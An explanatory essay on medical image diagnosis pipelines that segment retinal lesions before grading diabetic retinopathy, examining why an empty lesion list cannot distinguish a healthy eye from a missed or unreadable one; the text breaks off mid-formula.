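# When no lesions are found: telling a healthy image from a failed segmentation in medical image diagnosis

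## How a diagnosis is read off segmented lesions

A segment-then-classify pipeline is a computer system that diagnoses disease from a medical image in two stages. A neural network first segments the image, marking the pixels that belong to each lesion (a visible spot of damage). A second program then derives the diagnosis from the marked lesions alone. Suppose a clinic gives such a system a photograph of a diabetic patient's retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. If the network marks no lesions, the second program receives an empty list and returns "no disease".

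An empty list of lesions may mean that the patient is healthy. But a diseased eye produces the same empty list if the network misses every lesion, perhaps because the photograph is blurred or because the training images came from other cameras. Such a miss is a silent failure, meaning that nothing in the output shows it is wrong. To distinguish a healthy eye from a failed segmentation, a clinic can rely on the segmentation being good enough or check the photograph before accepting the result. It can also estimate the network's uncertainty, for instance by comparing several networks trained for the same task (an ensemble), or look for positive evidence that the eye is healthy. Judging these options requires knowing how the pipeline turns pixels into a grade.

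### The disease and its grading scale

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes does to the small blood vessels of the retina. *PARAGraph* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 34.6% of people with diabetes develop it. Microaneurysms, small bulges in the vessel walls, show up in a photograph as dark dots. Haemorrhages are larger dark blobs of leaked blood. FutureLearn's *Stages of Diabetic Retinopathy* explains that hard exudates are bright, sharp-edged deposits of lipid, while cotton-wool spots are pale, diffuse patches caused by poor blood supply to the retina. In advanced disease, new vessels grow that bleed easily.

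Doctors turn these findings into a grade. According to the American Academy of Ophthalmology's *International Clinical Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema Disease Severity Scales* (2002), the scale that researchers used in clinical trials had too many levels for everyday work and required comparison with standard photographs, and most physicians did not use it. A workshop of specialists therefore agreed on a simpler five-level scale in April 2002.

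| Grade | Name | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No apparent retinopathy | No abnormalities |
| 1 | Mild | Microaneurysms only |
| 2 | Moderate | More than microaneurysms, less than grade 3 |
| 3 | Severe | More than 20 haemorrhages in each quadrant of the retina, or beaded veins in two quadrants, or prominent abnormal small vessels in one; no sign of grade 4 |
| 4 | Proliferative | New vessels, or bleeding into or just behind the gel that fills the eye |

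An examiner assigns grades 1 to 4 based on the abnormalities found, and grade 0 when there are none to be found. Guideline Central's *Diabetic Retinopathy*, an edition of the Academy's guideline, lists the findings as those a doctor can observe when looking into the eye through a widened pupil. A pipeline keeps this wording but runs a network on a photograph instead of having a doctor look into the eye.

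### From pixels to a list of lesions

For every pixel $i$ and lesion type $j$, the segmentation network computes a probability $p_{i,j}$ that the pixel belongs to a lesion of that type. Pixels with a probability above a threshold $t_j$ form the mask for that type. Wei, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Learn to Segment Retinal Lesions and Beyond*, used a threshold of 0.5 for all eight of their lesion types. Uddin, Farhan and colleagues (2026), in *HierarchiRetina*, chose a threshold for each type, from 0.40 for cotton-wool spots down to 0.01 for microaneurysms. They set the microaneurysm threshold this low because their network found more microaneurysms as they lowered it. At 0.01, even a pixel with a 2% probability of belonging to a microaneurysm joins the mask. A low threshold makes an empty mask less likely for a diseased image, but also for a healthy one.

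Next, the system groups adjoining pixels of a mask into connected regions and treats each region as one lesion. It may discard tiny regions as noise. In *Explainable Diabetic Retinopathy Classification Based on Neural-Symbolic Learning*, Jang, Girard and Thiery kept only regions of more than 10 pixels in images of 1024 by 1024 pixels. Uddin and colleagues report that a microaneurysm is about 4 to 6 pixels across at that image size. A round dot 4 pixels across covers about 13 pixels, so if the network marks only three quarters of it, the filter discards it.

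What remains is the concept set: the list of lesions, with type, size and place, that the second stage receives. Without a size filter, the concept set is empty exactly when

$$\max_i p_{i,j} \le t_j \quad \text{for every lesion type } j.$$

Whether any lesions of a given type are found depends only on the highest-scoring pixel for that type in the image. An empty set of lesions is a true empty if the patient is healthy and a false empty if the patient is diseased.

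Training can push a network towards empty masks. In the 12,000 photographs that Wei and colleagues studied, lesions filled less than 1% of the pixels, compared with about 25% for the objects in a popular collection of everyday photographs. When the team trained with cross-entropy, a standard error measure that adds up mistakes pixel by pixel, the network easily learned to mark every pixel as healthy and still had a very low training error. The team replaced cross-entropy with a measure based on the Dice score, under which an all-healthy output receives nearly the worst possible value.

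### Measuring the first stage

The Dice score compares the network's mask $A$ with the mask $B$ that a human expert drew:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}.$$

If the expert outlines 20 pixels and the network marks 12, of which 8 coincide, the Dice score is (2 × 8)/(20 + 12), or 0.5. Perfect agreement gives 1. On a healthy image, the expert's mask is empty and the score is no longer useful, because even one falsely marked pixel gives 0, and a correct empty mask gives 0/0, which is undefined unless the researchers assign it a value.

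For an empty set, it matters more how many lesions the network finds at all. Lesion sensitivity is the share of individual lesions found. Image sensitivity is the share of diseased images in which the network finds at least one lesion. The two can differ widely, as the test results of Uddin and colleagues show. They measured image sensitivity separately for each lesion type, using only images that contain that type.

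| Lesion | Dice score | Lesion sensitivity | Image sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard exudates | 0.579 | 0.476 | 1.000 |
| Haemorrhages | 0.510 | 0.412 | 1.000 |
| Cotton-wool spots | 0.408 | 0.421 | 0.971 |
| Microaneurysms | 0.184 | 0.405 | 0.977 |

A network that misses six microaneurysms in ten still finds at least one in nearly every image because most images contain several. If the network finds each lesion with probability $s$, independently of the others, it finds at least one of $n$ lesions with probability $1-(1-s)^n$. With $s = 0.405$, this probability is 0.405 for an eye with one microaneurysm, 0.925 for five and 0.974 for seven. False empty segmentations are therefore most likely to come from eyes with very few lesions. The assumption of independence fails in blurred images because blur hides all the lesions together.

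The figures in the table probably make the network look better than it is. Before the test, Uddin and colleagues removed the hardest cases, which are images with almost empty expert masks (for microaneurysms, 10 marked pixels or fewer). Also, only about a quarter of the regions that the network marked as microaneurysms matched a real one.

### From the list to a grade

The simplest second stage is a set of written rules. Krzemińska-Ściga built a screening prototype of this kind for *Fundus Image Segmentation for Clinical Application*, a master's project at the University of Bern with the company Ikerian (formerly RetinAI). The prototype counts the lesions of each type and applies the international scale to the counts. Microaneurysms alone give grade 1, a single haemorrhage raises the grade to at least 2, and finding no lesions gives grade 0.

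Krzemińska-Ściga also fed the same counts to two classifiers that learn from graded examples, a decision tree and a random forest (which combines many decision trees). Both agreed better with the doctors' grades than the rules did. Krzemińska-Ściga takes this as a hint that doctors do not strictly follow the written scale. Another possible reason is that a learned classifier, unlike a fixed rule, can adapt to the segmentation's habitual errors, for example by treating one or two marked microaneurysms as noise. Those errors were large. On a public collection, the segmentation scored 55.64 out of 100 for hard exudates but 12.05 for microaneurysms, on a measure that combines the share of lesion pixels found with the share of marked pixels that are correct. *Diabetic retinopathy grading with respect to the segmented lesions*, a thesis from the University of Waterloo, describes another rule-based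 system, with nine lesion networks. Microaneurysms were also among its weak points, and according to the thesis, such errors carry over into the grade.

Jang and colleagues used a small neural network instead of rules. Their system, ExplainDR, marks four lesion types and counts the regions of each, so the network receives four numbers per image, such as 33 microaneurysms, 13 haemorrhages, 5 cotton-wool spots and 27 hard exudates. A second version sorts the regions of each type into small, medium and large, which gives twelve numbers. On 103 test photographs from an Indian collection, an image counted as correct only if the system got both the retinopathy grade and a separate grade for swelling at the centre of the retina right. Accuracy was 0.476 (49 images) with four numbers and 0.602 (62 images) with twelve. The best entry in the public challenge on the same images graded the photographs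 directly and reached 0.631.

ExplainDR prints its lesion counts beside each grade, so a reader can compare them. It graded one image as mild although it had listed one microaneurysm, five haemorrhages and four cotton-wool spots, and a mild grade on the scale means microaneurysms only. It graded another as proliferative from microaneurysms, haemorrhages and hard exudates, although that grade depends on new vessels or on bleeding outside the retina, and the network has no category for new vessels. When no region remains, the vector is twelve zeros. The trained second stage then returns the same grade for every such image, and the reader has no listed lesions to check it against.

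Lesion counts don't record where the lesions lie, but a graph can. Each lesion becomes a node that holds its type, size and place, and links join the nodes. A neural network passes information along these links before it computes the grade. Legault, Playout and colleagues (2025), in *Graph-based representation of retinal lesions for an interpretable diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy*, built graphs from segmented lesions, and PARAGraph adds nodes for the optic disc and the whole image. A graph with only lesion nodes is empty when no lesions are segmented.

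### Why the grade should pass through the lesions

Networks that grade a photograph directly often score higher than those that segment lesions first, and Krzemińska-Ściga says this applies to the prototype. The argument for segmenting first is that a doctor can check the grade against lesions visible in the photograph and follow them from one visit to the next.

Reading a diagnosis off a segmentation can also be more accurate than using an ordinary classifier. In *A case for reframing automated medical image classification as segmentation*, Hooper, Chen and colleagues compared ordinary classifiers with a rule that calls an image positive if more than a set number of its pixels pass the threshold. On chest X-rays for collapsed lungs, photographs of skin lesions and CT scans for broken necks, the rule separated positive from negative images better by 2.8% to 10.0% when they trained on a tenth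 of the data, and by 0.6% to 6.1% when they used all of it. Pixel labels give a network more to learn from and make it harder for the network to rely on background features that tend to accompany the disease, such as a chest drain. Hooper and colleagues restrict the method to tasks where an image is positive if and only if at least one of its pixels truly belongs to the abnormality. This condition applies to the true mask, but the rule uses the predicted mask, which in a false empty contains no abnormal pixels even though the true mask does.

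Segment-then-classify pipelines closely resemble the concept bottleneck model, which *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes in general form. One function $g$ turns an image $x$ into concepts that people understand, and another function $f$ turns the concepts into a prediction, so the prediction $f(g(x))$ depends on the image only through the concepts. In the paper's main medical example, the concepts are ten findings on a knee X-ray, such as bone spurs, and the prediction is the severity of arthritis. The best bottleneck versions had a slightly smaller error than a network that predicted severity directly from the X-ray (0.418 against 0.441). A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact can delete it and see how the prediction changes. *Vision-Language Models Guided Graph Concept Reasoning for Interpretable Diabetic Retinopathy Diagnosis*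 (Xu, Luo and colleagues) applies the idea to the retina, using lesion types as concepts that an ophthalmologist can correct.

Koh and colleagues also distinguish ways of training $f$, and the choice affects how $f$ interprets an empty set. If $f$ is trained on concepts that experts recorded, its training data include none of the segmentation's misses. If it is trained on predicted concepts, as in ExplainDR, some of its empty training examples may come from diseased eyes, and it can learn how often that happens. However, it can only learn an average over all empty sets, and it cannot distinguish a blurred photograph from a sharp one because blur is not among the concepts. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) raises the general point that a bottleneck may lose information that the experts' concepts do not capture.

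Designers can also give the grading network the photograph, but then the lesions may no longer explain the grade. Uddin and colleagues did this and tested what the masks contributed by removing them and by swapping them for others. The agreement between the system's grades and the true ones changed by no more than 0.0003 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so the grades came from the photograph.

### Unfamiliar images and unreadable images

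An in-distribution image resembles the images the network was trained on. Uddin and colleagues took their 58,689 test photographs from the same six public collections as their training images, so a typical sharp photograph among them is in-distribution for their networks. An out-of-distribution image differs from the training images in its quality, camera, population, disease or subject. For example, a new camera may produce a sharp photograph that shows the retina in different colours, which a doctor can still grade easily. An ungradable image is one that a trained human grader judges too poor to diagnose from, for instance because a cataract obscures the retina.

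Whether an ungradable image is also out-of-distribution depends on the training images. Zhang and colleagues removed ungradable photographs from their largest collection before training, so the veiled photograph would be out-of-distribution for a grader trained on the rest. Uddin and colleagues kept such photographs and trained their grading network to recognise them. For that network, the veiled photograph can be in-distribution, so a test for unfamiliar images can pass it even though nobody could read it. The photograph from the new camera is gradable but out-of-distribution, so a test for poor quality can pass it even though the network may handle it badly.

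Uddin and colleagues gave "ungradable" its own output because it describes the photograph, not the disease. If it had been a grade on the severity scale, an unreadable picture would have ranked above proliferative retinopathy. With a separate output, the system can withhold a diagnosis and either send the image to a person or send the patient for a new photograph.

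## What an empty lesion set can and cannot show

A system can withhold a diagnosis only if it has some sign that the image is doubtful, and an empty concept set contains no such sign.

### One answer for every empty set

Let $g$ again be the first stage and $f$ the second, and take two photographs: $x_1$ of a healthy eye, and $x_2$ of a diseased eye in which the network misses every lesion. Both concept sets are empty, so

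$$f(g(x_1)) = f(\varnothing) = f(g(x_2)).$$

The equation holds whatever $f$ is. A designer may replace written rules with a large neural network, or train that network on ten times as many graded eyes, and the two patients will still get the same answer. If $f$ makes random choices, as language models often do, the answers may vary from run to run, but each answer has the same probability for both patients. Improving the second stage can therefore change the diagnosis that follows from an empty set, but it can't help the system distinguish the healthy eye from the diseased one.

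*Deep Sets* (2017) gives a general form for such a stage. The paper proves that every function of a set has the form

$$f(X) = \rho\Big(\sum_{x \in X} \phi(x)\Big)$$

if the possible elements are countable, which is true of lesions that a computer describes with finite precision. Here $\phi$ turns each lesion into numbers, and $\rho$ turns their total into a grade. A sum with no terms is zero, so an empty set always gets the grade $\rho(0)$. Training can move this value but cannot split it in two.

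A more general version of this problem is called feature collapse. Before a neural network classifies an image, it reduces the image to a list of internal numbers, its features. According to *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021), a network can learn to discard so much of the image that unfamiliar images have the same features as familiar ones. No test based on those features can then detect the unfamiliar images. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) describes how this affects a Gaussian process, a statistical method that assigns high confidence to inputs resembling its training data. The method assigns the same high confidence to an unfamiliar image if its features look familiar. Training does not always cause collapse in such networks, and designers can counteract it. The thresholds in a segment-then-classify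 pipeline, however, cause it by design, because they reduce every image without a pixel above them to the same empty lesion set.

The argument holds only if $f$ receives nothing but the concept set. Suppose the first stage also passes on the highest pixel probability for each lesion type. With a threshold of 0.5, an image whose highest value is 0.48 and an image whose highest value is 0.01 both give an empty set, but $f$ could now treat them differently. The extra input could also be a measure of blur or a record of whether the network found the optic disc. Only tests can show whether any such input separates healthy eyes from failed segmentations.

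### What second stages return when they receive nothing

Written grading rules usually assign a grade directly to an empty lesion set. The first row of the lesion-to-grade table in *Predicting Risk of Developing Diabetic Retinopathy using Deep Learning* (2020) maps "No lesions" to "No DR" (no diabetic retinopathy). In that study, graders at a screening programme had looked for the lesions. *Distribution of Microaneurysms and Hemorrhages* applies the rule of the public MESSIDOR collection, which assigns level 0 when the counts of microaneurysms and haemorrhages are both zero. There, software counted the lesions and two ophthalmologists checked the counts. A pipeline that applies either rule to unchecked segmentation output assigns the same grade without any human check.

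The MESSIDOR rule also assigns level 0 to an eye whose only lesions are hard exudates, because it does not count them. An eye with new vessels and no other lesion meets the conditions for both level 0 and level 3, the most severe, so its grade depends on which condition the program tests first.

Trained second stages have default answers too, though nobody wrote them down. *An effective and comprehensible method to detect and evaluate retinal damage* describes a decision tree with nine inputs: five lesion counts and four ratios of lesion area. When the segmentation finds nothing, all nine are zero and the tree returns one fixed grade, as ExplainDR's network does for its twelve zeros. Logistic regression, another common choice, gives each grade $k$ a score

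$$z_k = b_k + \sum_j w_{kj}\, n_j,$$

where $n_j$ is the number of lesions of type $j$, the $w_{kj}$ are learned weights and $b_k$ is a learned constant, the bias term. For an empty set, only the bias terms remain, and the grade with the largest one wins. Storås and Sundgaard (2024), in *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification*, also used logistic regression, but their network passes on a continuous value for each lesion type instead of a count. Two images without a detected lesion can therefore still get different scores.

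One lung-cancer system allows explicitly for missed lesions. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluate the Malignancy of Pulmonary Nodules*, trained a network to find nodules (small, usually round lesions) in CT scans and to estimate the probability $P_i$ that each one is cancerous. A standard way to combine the estimates, called noisy-or, treats the nodules as independent causes:

$$P = 1 - \prod_i (1 - P_i).$$

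With no nodules, the product is 1 and the patient's probability of cancer is exactly 0. Liao and colleagues added an imaginary nodule with a probability $P_d$ that the system learns during training:

$$P = 1 - (1 - P_d)\prod_i (1 - P_i).$$

The team added the imaginary nodule because, without it, training on a scan with a missed cancer would teach the system to attribute the cancer to the harmless nodules it did find. The change lowered the error from 0.4185 to 0.4060 on the test scans of a 2017 competition, which the team won. It also means an empty list no longer implies zero risk. But $P_d$ is the same for every scan. The system considers five nodules per scan and fills any free places with blank images, which add only another constant. A cancer patient with no detected nodule therefore gets the same estimate as a healthy person with none. In one of the team's examples, the system detected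 no nodule in a healthy person and correctly called them healthy. In the two missed cancers the team shows, it found no significant nodule and gave a very low probability of cancer.

Averages fail more visibly. The mean size of no lesions is 0/0, so the program either reports an error or substitutes a value the programmer chose, typically zero, which then looks like a real measurement.

A network that grades an image by summing or averaging the nodes of a graph will again get zero or 0/0 if the graph is empty. PARAGraph pools the lesions of each type into a further node, which also has nothing to pool when no lesions are found. Zhang and colleagues say they added nodes for the anatomy and the whole image because the lesion nodes depend on segmentation quality. These added nodes can still carry information when all the lesions are missing.

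### Five causes of an empty set

An image can lead to an empty set for any of these reasons:

- The eye is healthy, and the empty set is a true empty.
- The image is unreadable, even for a doctor.
- The image is readable but unfamiliar, and the network's probabilities stay below the thresholds even on lesions that a doctor would see.
- The image is ordinary, and the network misses the lesion anyway.
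- The eye has a disease whose signs are not in the vocabulary, the set of lesion types that the network can mark.

Human graders can tell some of these cases apart, but a concept set has no entry for an unreadable image. Uddin and colleagues describe graders as first deciding whether there is any retinopathy, then looking for the lesions that define the grade, and finally either assigning a grade or referring an image they cannot read.

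In ordinary images, segmentation mostly misses microaneurysms. The segmentation in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks in Diabetic Retinopathy Grading* also failed on them more often than on other lesions. An eye with mild retinopathy has no larger lesions, so if its microaneurysms are missed, the lesion set is empty. Checking the photograph for defects is little help here, because there is nothing wrong with it.

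### Signs outside the vocabulary

Checking the photograph doesn't help with the fifth cause either. Many pipelines mark only microaneurysms, haemorrhages, hard exudates and cotton-wool spots, but the grading scale also uses beaded veins, abnormal small vessels within the retina, and new vessels. *Retinal lesion annotation on fundus imaging* derived grades by rule from lesions that annotators outlined. The annotators did not outline any of these three signs, so the paper could not fully apply the rules for the most severe stages.

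The vocabulary is narrow partly because examples are scarce. *A Benchmark for Studying Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020) presents FGADR, a collection of 1,842 photographs in which experts looked for many types of lesion. It reports that abnormal small vessels, new vessels, laser marks and the membranes of advanced disease rarely appear. Storås and Sundgaard count 159 photographs with outlined abnormal small vessels and 49 with outlined new vessels. Yet 287 of the photographs have grade 4. At least 238 of those have no outlined new vessels, so their grade must rest on another sign or on vessels that nobody outlined.

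Storås and Sundgaard compared two sets of concepts. One network predicted whether the four common lesion types were present, and another also predicted abnormal small vessels and new vessels. Both used logistic regression to turn the predictions into a grade. Only FGADR has annotations for all six types, so the six-concept network was trained on FGADR alone, while the four-concept network could also use three other collections. The table gives the results on FGADR test photographs and on a larger test set that combines four collections. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for the five grades, so rare grades count as much as common ones.

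| Vocabulary | Test set | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four concepts | FGADR | 52.9% | 51.7% |
| Six concepts | FGADR | 55.0% | 56.0% |
| Four concepts | Combined | 71.9% | 44.8% |
| Six concepts | Combined | 24.8% | 39.9% |

On FGADR, the six-concept network graded better, even though the four-concept network had more training data and was better at recognising the four lesion types they shared. Storås and Sundgaard conclude that lacking information about the two kinds of vessels seems to have hurt the grading. The evidence for this is weak, because about a tenth of FGADR served as the test set, so the 2.1-point difference in accuracy amounts to roughly four photographs. The networks also differed in their training data. The results on the combined test set show a drawback of the wider vocabulary, because the six-concept network had learned from a single collection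 and did badly on photographs from elsewhere.

In one example, the six-concept system graded a photograph 3 instead of 4 because the network had missed the new vessels. When the researchers set that concept to "present" by hand, the system gave grade 4. A system with only four concepts would have had no entry for new vessels to correct.

A pipeline that recognises only a few lesion types will more often assign too low a grade than find no lesions at all. In FGADR, the number of lesions of all types generally rises with the grade, so an eye with new vessels usually has haemorrhages as well. Eyes that have had laser treatment are a possible exception. The lesion-to-grade table in *Predicting Risk of Developing Diabetic Retinopathy using Deep Learning* lists the scars of panretinal photocoagulation, a laser treatment applied across much of the retina, as a sign of proliferative retinopathy.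 If an eye has these scars and no other lesion, a network that marks only the four common types should return an empty set even from a perfect photograph. The pipeline would then report no disease, although the table places the eye in the most severe grade.

### Treating the unrecorded as absent

A program that turns an empty set into "no disease" relies on the closed-world assumption that whatever is not on record is absent. A traveller who sees no three o'clock morning train on a railway timetable can conclude that none runs, because the railway company lists all its trains. An empty list of lesions justifies the same kind of conclusion only if the vocabulary covers every sign of the disease and the network has not missed all of the signs in the image. Under the opposite, open-world assumption, an empty list leaves the presence of lesions unknown. A list can also come with a statement of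 which parts are complete. If an empty list is complete for haemorrhages but not for microaneurysms, a program may infer that there are no haemorrhages but must treat the presence of microaneurysms as unknown.

Grading texts describe the eye itself. For example, the English screening programme gives its lowest grade, R0, when "no features of diabetic retinopathy are present". A pipeline can test only whether the segmentation network has marked any of these features, not whether the eye has them.

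Rovai and Rovai (2026), in *One Scale, Four Texts*, measured how many decisions can depend on the closed-world assumption. They translated four published grading texts into formal rules over 24 findings, keeping every reading that a text's wording allows where it was ambiguous. They then applied the rules to 927 photographs in which experts had annotated lesions. The annotations do not cover all 24 findings, so Rovai and Rovai first treated everything unrecorded as absent, including thickening of the retina, which a single colour photograph cannot show.

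In one of their collections, with 757 photographs, the English text and the 2017 version of the international scale both gave a definite referral decision for 570 eyes, and the decisions differed for 153 of these (26.8%). Rovai and Rovai then treated thickening as unknown instead of absent and kept every other assumption. Both texts now gave a definite decision for only 147 eyes, and the decisions matched for all of them. For the other 423 eyes, at least one text's decision had depended on assuming that thickening, which the camera cannot record, was absent.

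The assumption also carried over to trained networks. Rovai and Rovai trained three classifiers, each on the referral labels from a different text. On photographs where the labels differed, each classifier's output matched the label from its own text in 75% to 85% of cases. Every difference between the English labels and the others disappeared when thickening was left undetermined, because the English text then gave those eyes no definite label. A clinic that uses a classifier trained on the English labels therefore relies on an assumption about thickening that the output does not show.

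These figures show that treating an unrecorded finding as absent can determine a large share of a program's decisions. They don't indicate how often a segmentation network returns an empty set for an image that contains lesions, because they come from human annotations and from a finding that no photograph shows.

Rovai and Rovai also studied what happens when a text provides no answer. The English text has no retinopathy grade for an eye whose only lesion is a hard exudate away from the centre of the retina. The exudate rules out R0, and the next grade includes an exudate only when other signs are present. A person picks a sensible grade without noticing the gap, and software returns whatever its programmer decided. The researchers gave language models 13 cases with such gaps and allowed "none" as an answer. Even when told to apply the text exactly as written, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next with its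 reasoning switched off returned a single grade for 12 of them. Claude Opus 5.5 answered "none" to all 13.

A more careful second stage can thus detect a lesion list that the grading text does not cover. But the international scale does cover an empty list, which it assigns grade 0. A system that applies the scale correctly will therefore return "no retinopathy" even when the list is empty because the segmentation failed.

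### How strong the evidence is

An empty set is evidence of health to the extent that healthy images produce it more often than diseased ones. Bayes' rule turns these frequencies into the probability of disease $D$ given an empty set, where $H$ stands for a healthy eye:

$$P(D \mid \varnothing) = \frac{P(\varnothing \mid D)\,P(D)}{P(\varnothing \mid D)\,P(D) + P(\varnothing \mid H)\,P(H)}.$$

These invented figures show how the rule works. A clinic processes 10,000 images, of which 800 are unfamiliar to the network. Diseased eyes account for 30% of both the familiar and the unfamiliar images. Among familiar images, the lesion set is empty for 5% of diseased eyes and 90% of healthy ones. Among unfamiliar images, it is empty for 70% of diseased eyes and 95% of healthy ones.

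| | Familiar | Unfamiliar | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 9,200 | 800 | 10,000 |
| Diseased | 2,760 | 240 | 3,000 |
| Empty sets from diseased eyes | 138 | 168 | 306 |
| Empty sets from healthy eyes | 5,796 | 532 | 6,328 |
| All empty sets | 5,934 | 700 | 6,634 |
| Share of empty sets with disease | 2.3% | 24% | 4.6% |

An empty set lowers the probability of disease from 30% to 2.3% for a familiar image, but only to 24% for an unfamiliar one. In unfamiliar images, diseased eyes produce empty sets almost as often as healthy eyes do. If a network returned an empty set for every image, the probability would stay at 30%.

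A second stage that receives only the concept set can at best learn the overall disease risk of 4.6% for empty sets. This is right on average, but it is about twice the true risk for familiar images and about a fifth of the true risk for unfamiliar ones. If the second stage must choose one answer, it can report "no disease" for all 6,634 empty sets and miss 306 diseased eyes, or refer them all to a doctor, including 6,328 healthy eyes. If the clinic also knew whether each image was familiar, it could use a risk of 2.3% for familiar images and 24% for unfamiliar ones, and handle the two groups differently.

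In this example, unfamiliar images make up 8% of the total but produce 55% of the false empties (168 of 306). That share stays the same however common the disease is, as long as it is equally common in both groups. If only 2% of the images were unfamiliar, they would produce 22% of the false empties. The disease may not be equally common in practice, because diabetes also promotes cataracts, so patients with advanced disease may have poor photographs more often. An empty set from a poor photograph would then be more likely to be false than the example suggests. Even a perfect test for unfamiliar images would leave the 138 false empties from familiar ones.

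### Recording why a list is empty

DICOM, the standard that hospitals use to store and exchange medical images, already provides a place to record why a result has no findings. For software that looks for abnormalities in chest images, *Content Mapping Resource* (2026) requires a code for "if and why" the summary of findings is empty. There are three codes for a result without findings: all algorithms succeeded, some failed, or none succeeded. *Explanatory Information* (2024) distinguishes the same three situations for breast X-rays. A program that reads the code can distinguish a failed analysis from a successful one that found nothing.

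But FHIR, a standard for exchanging health records, uses "succeeded" in the first of these codes to mean only that all attempted detection and analysis ran to completion. A segmentation network that processes a blurred photograph and marks nothing has also run to completion. If no program crashed in the invented clinic, all 6,634 empty sets would carry the code for success without findings, including the 306 from diseased eyes.

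HL7's *List Empty Reasons* (2026) comes closer to distinguishing a healthy image from a failed segmentation. HL7, the organisation behind FHIR, wrote these codes to explain why a list in a health record, such as a patient's allergies or medications, is empty. "Nil known" means that a clinician has judged, after reasonable investigation, that there is nothing to list. The definition explicitly excludes a default that a computer fills in because it has no other information. "Unavailable" means that nobody could obtain the information, for instance because the patient was unconscious. An unreadable retinal photograph would fit "unavailable", and a clear photograph of a healthy eye would fit "nil known" once a clinician had examined it. A pipeline needs a measurement from outside the lesion list, such as the photograph's sharpness, to suggest either code.

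## When relying on the segmentation works and when it fails

The simplest way to handle an empty lesion list is to read it as "no disease", without measuring anything else. This works if the segmentation is good enough, even on poor or unfamiliar images. It was the idea behind Daphne, a program from the University of Surrey for finding microaneurysms. According to *An Automated Detection System for Microaneurysms*, its developers wanted it to be so sensitive that any image without a detected microaneurysm could count as free of retinopathy.

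### Many lesions, one detection

A single detection keeps the set from being empty. If misses are independent, a network with lesion sensitivity $s$ misses all $n$ lesions in an eye with probability $(1-s)^n$. Published values of $s$ for microaneurysms vary widely. *An Ensemble Deep Learning Based Approach for Red Lesion Detection* (2017) combined hand-designed image features with a neural network and found 28.9% of microaneurysms at a setting that allowed one false mark per image on average. Each method alone found about 20%. *A Deep Learning-Based Unified Framework for Red Lesions Detection* (2021) reports 81.6% on one public collection with a threshold of 0.1, and Uddin and colleagues report 40.5%. These values give a range for $s$ in the formula, but they don't rank the three systems, which used different photographs and made different numbers of false marks.

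| Lesion sensitivity $s$ | One lesion | Five lesions | Ten lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.289 | 71% | 18% | 3.3% |
| 0.405 | 59.5% | 7.5% | 0.6% |
| 0.816 | 18% | 0.02% | under 0.001% |

Even a mediocre network rarely misses every lesion in an eye that has ten. If an eye has only one microaneurysm, the chance of missing it is $1-s$, where $s$ is the probability that the network finds a given lesion. A clinic that wants to miss at most 5% of such eyes therefore needs a network that finds at least 95% of microaneurysms.

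Results from another part of Uddin and colleagues' system fit this pattern. Before segmentation, a screening network classifies the whole photograph as diseased or healthy. It detected 97.8% of the eyes with severe or proliferative retinopathy but only 64.5% of those with mild retinopathy. Mild and moderate cases made up 97% of the 2,459 diseased eyes it missed. These misses are not empty segmentations, because the network doesn't segment lesions, but they suggest that it is much safer to read a negative result as "no severe disease" than as "no disease".

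False marks also make the policy fail, and lowering the threshold makes them more common. Suppose a network makes one false mark per image on average and the marks fall on images at random. A healthy image then stays empty with probability $e^{-1}$, or 37%, so the other 63% of healthy patients get a list with at least one false lesion. In a diseased eye, a false mark can make the set non-empty even when the network has missed every real lesion.

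### One cause that hides every lesion

The formula holds only if misses are independent, but all the lesions in a photograph share the same focus, lighting and camera.

Blur is the easiest case to work out. Model a lesion as a round spot whose contrast fades outwards as a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma_l$, and the blur as another bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma_b$. The fraction of the spot's peak contrast that survives is

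$$\frac{\sigma_l^2}{\sigma_l^2 + \sigma_b^2}.$$

A blur of 1 pixel halves the contrast of a microaneurysm with $\sigma_l = 1$ pixel, and a blur of 3 pixels leaves 10% of it. A haemorrhage with $\sigma_l = 5$ pixels keeps 96% and 74% of its contrast under the same blurs, respectively. So blur can empty the lesion set of an eye with mild retinopathy while leaving the larger lesions of more advanced disease visible.

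The following figures are invented to show how much this matters. Suppose $s$ is 0.405 on 92% of images and falls to 0.05 on the other 8%, which are blurred or come from an unfamiliar camera. The chance of missing all $n$ lesions is now an average over the two groups:

$$0.92 \times 0.595^n + 0.08 \times 0.95^n.$$

| Lesions in the eye | $s$ = 0.405 on all images | $s$ = 0.05 on 8% of images |
|---|---|---|
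| 1 | 59.5% | 62.3% |
| 5 | 7.5% | 13.1% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 5.3% |
| 20 | 0.003% | 2.9% |

Poor images hardly change the chance of a complete miss for an eye with one lesion, but they make it about nine times as high for an eye with ten. With ten lesions, 90% of the complete misses come from the 8% of images that are poor. Having more lesions still lowers the chance of a complete miss, but slowly. If the network found nothing on the poor images, that chance would never fall below 8%, however many lesions the eye had.

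This is hard to see from the average lesion sensitivity, which drops only from 0.405 to 0.377 in the example, as it might for a slightly weaker network. Putting 0.377 into the simple formula $(1-s)^n$ gives a 0.9% chance of missing all ten lesions, about a sixth of the true figure. When sensitivity varies between images, the formula always underestimates this chance for eyes with two or more lesions, because $(1-s)^n$ is then a convex function of $s$.

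The example also shows that better segmentation would help most on the poor images. Raising $s$ from 0.05 to 0.2 on those images lowers the chance of missing all ten lesions from 5.3% to 1.4%, while raising it from 0.405 to 0.6 on the ordinary images lowers the chance only to 4.8%. A developer who tests only on ordinary images would not see the larger improvement.

### How a lesion disappears on its way to the list

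A lesion can drop out at several steps between the camera and the concept set. The first problem comes from training, where the scarcity of lesion pixels pulls the network towards "healthy". In odds form, Bayes' rule shows how strong this pull is:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = L \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi},$$

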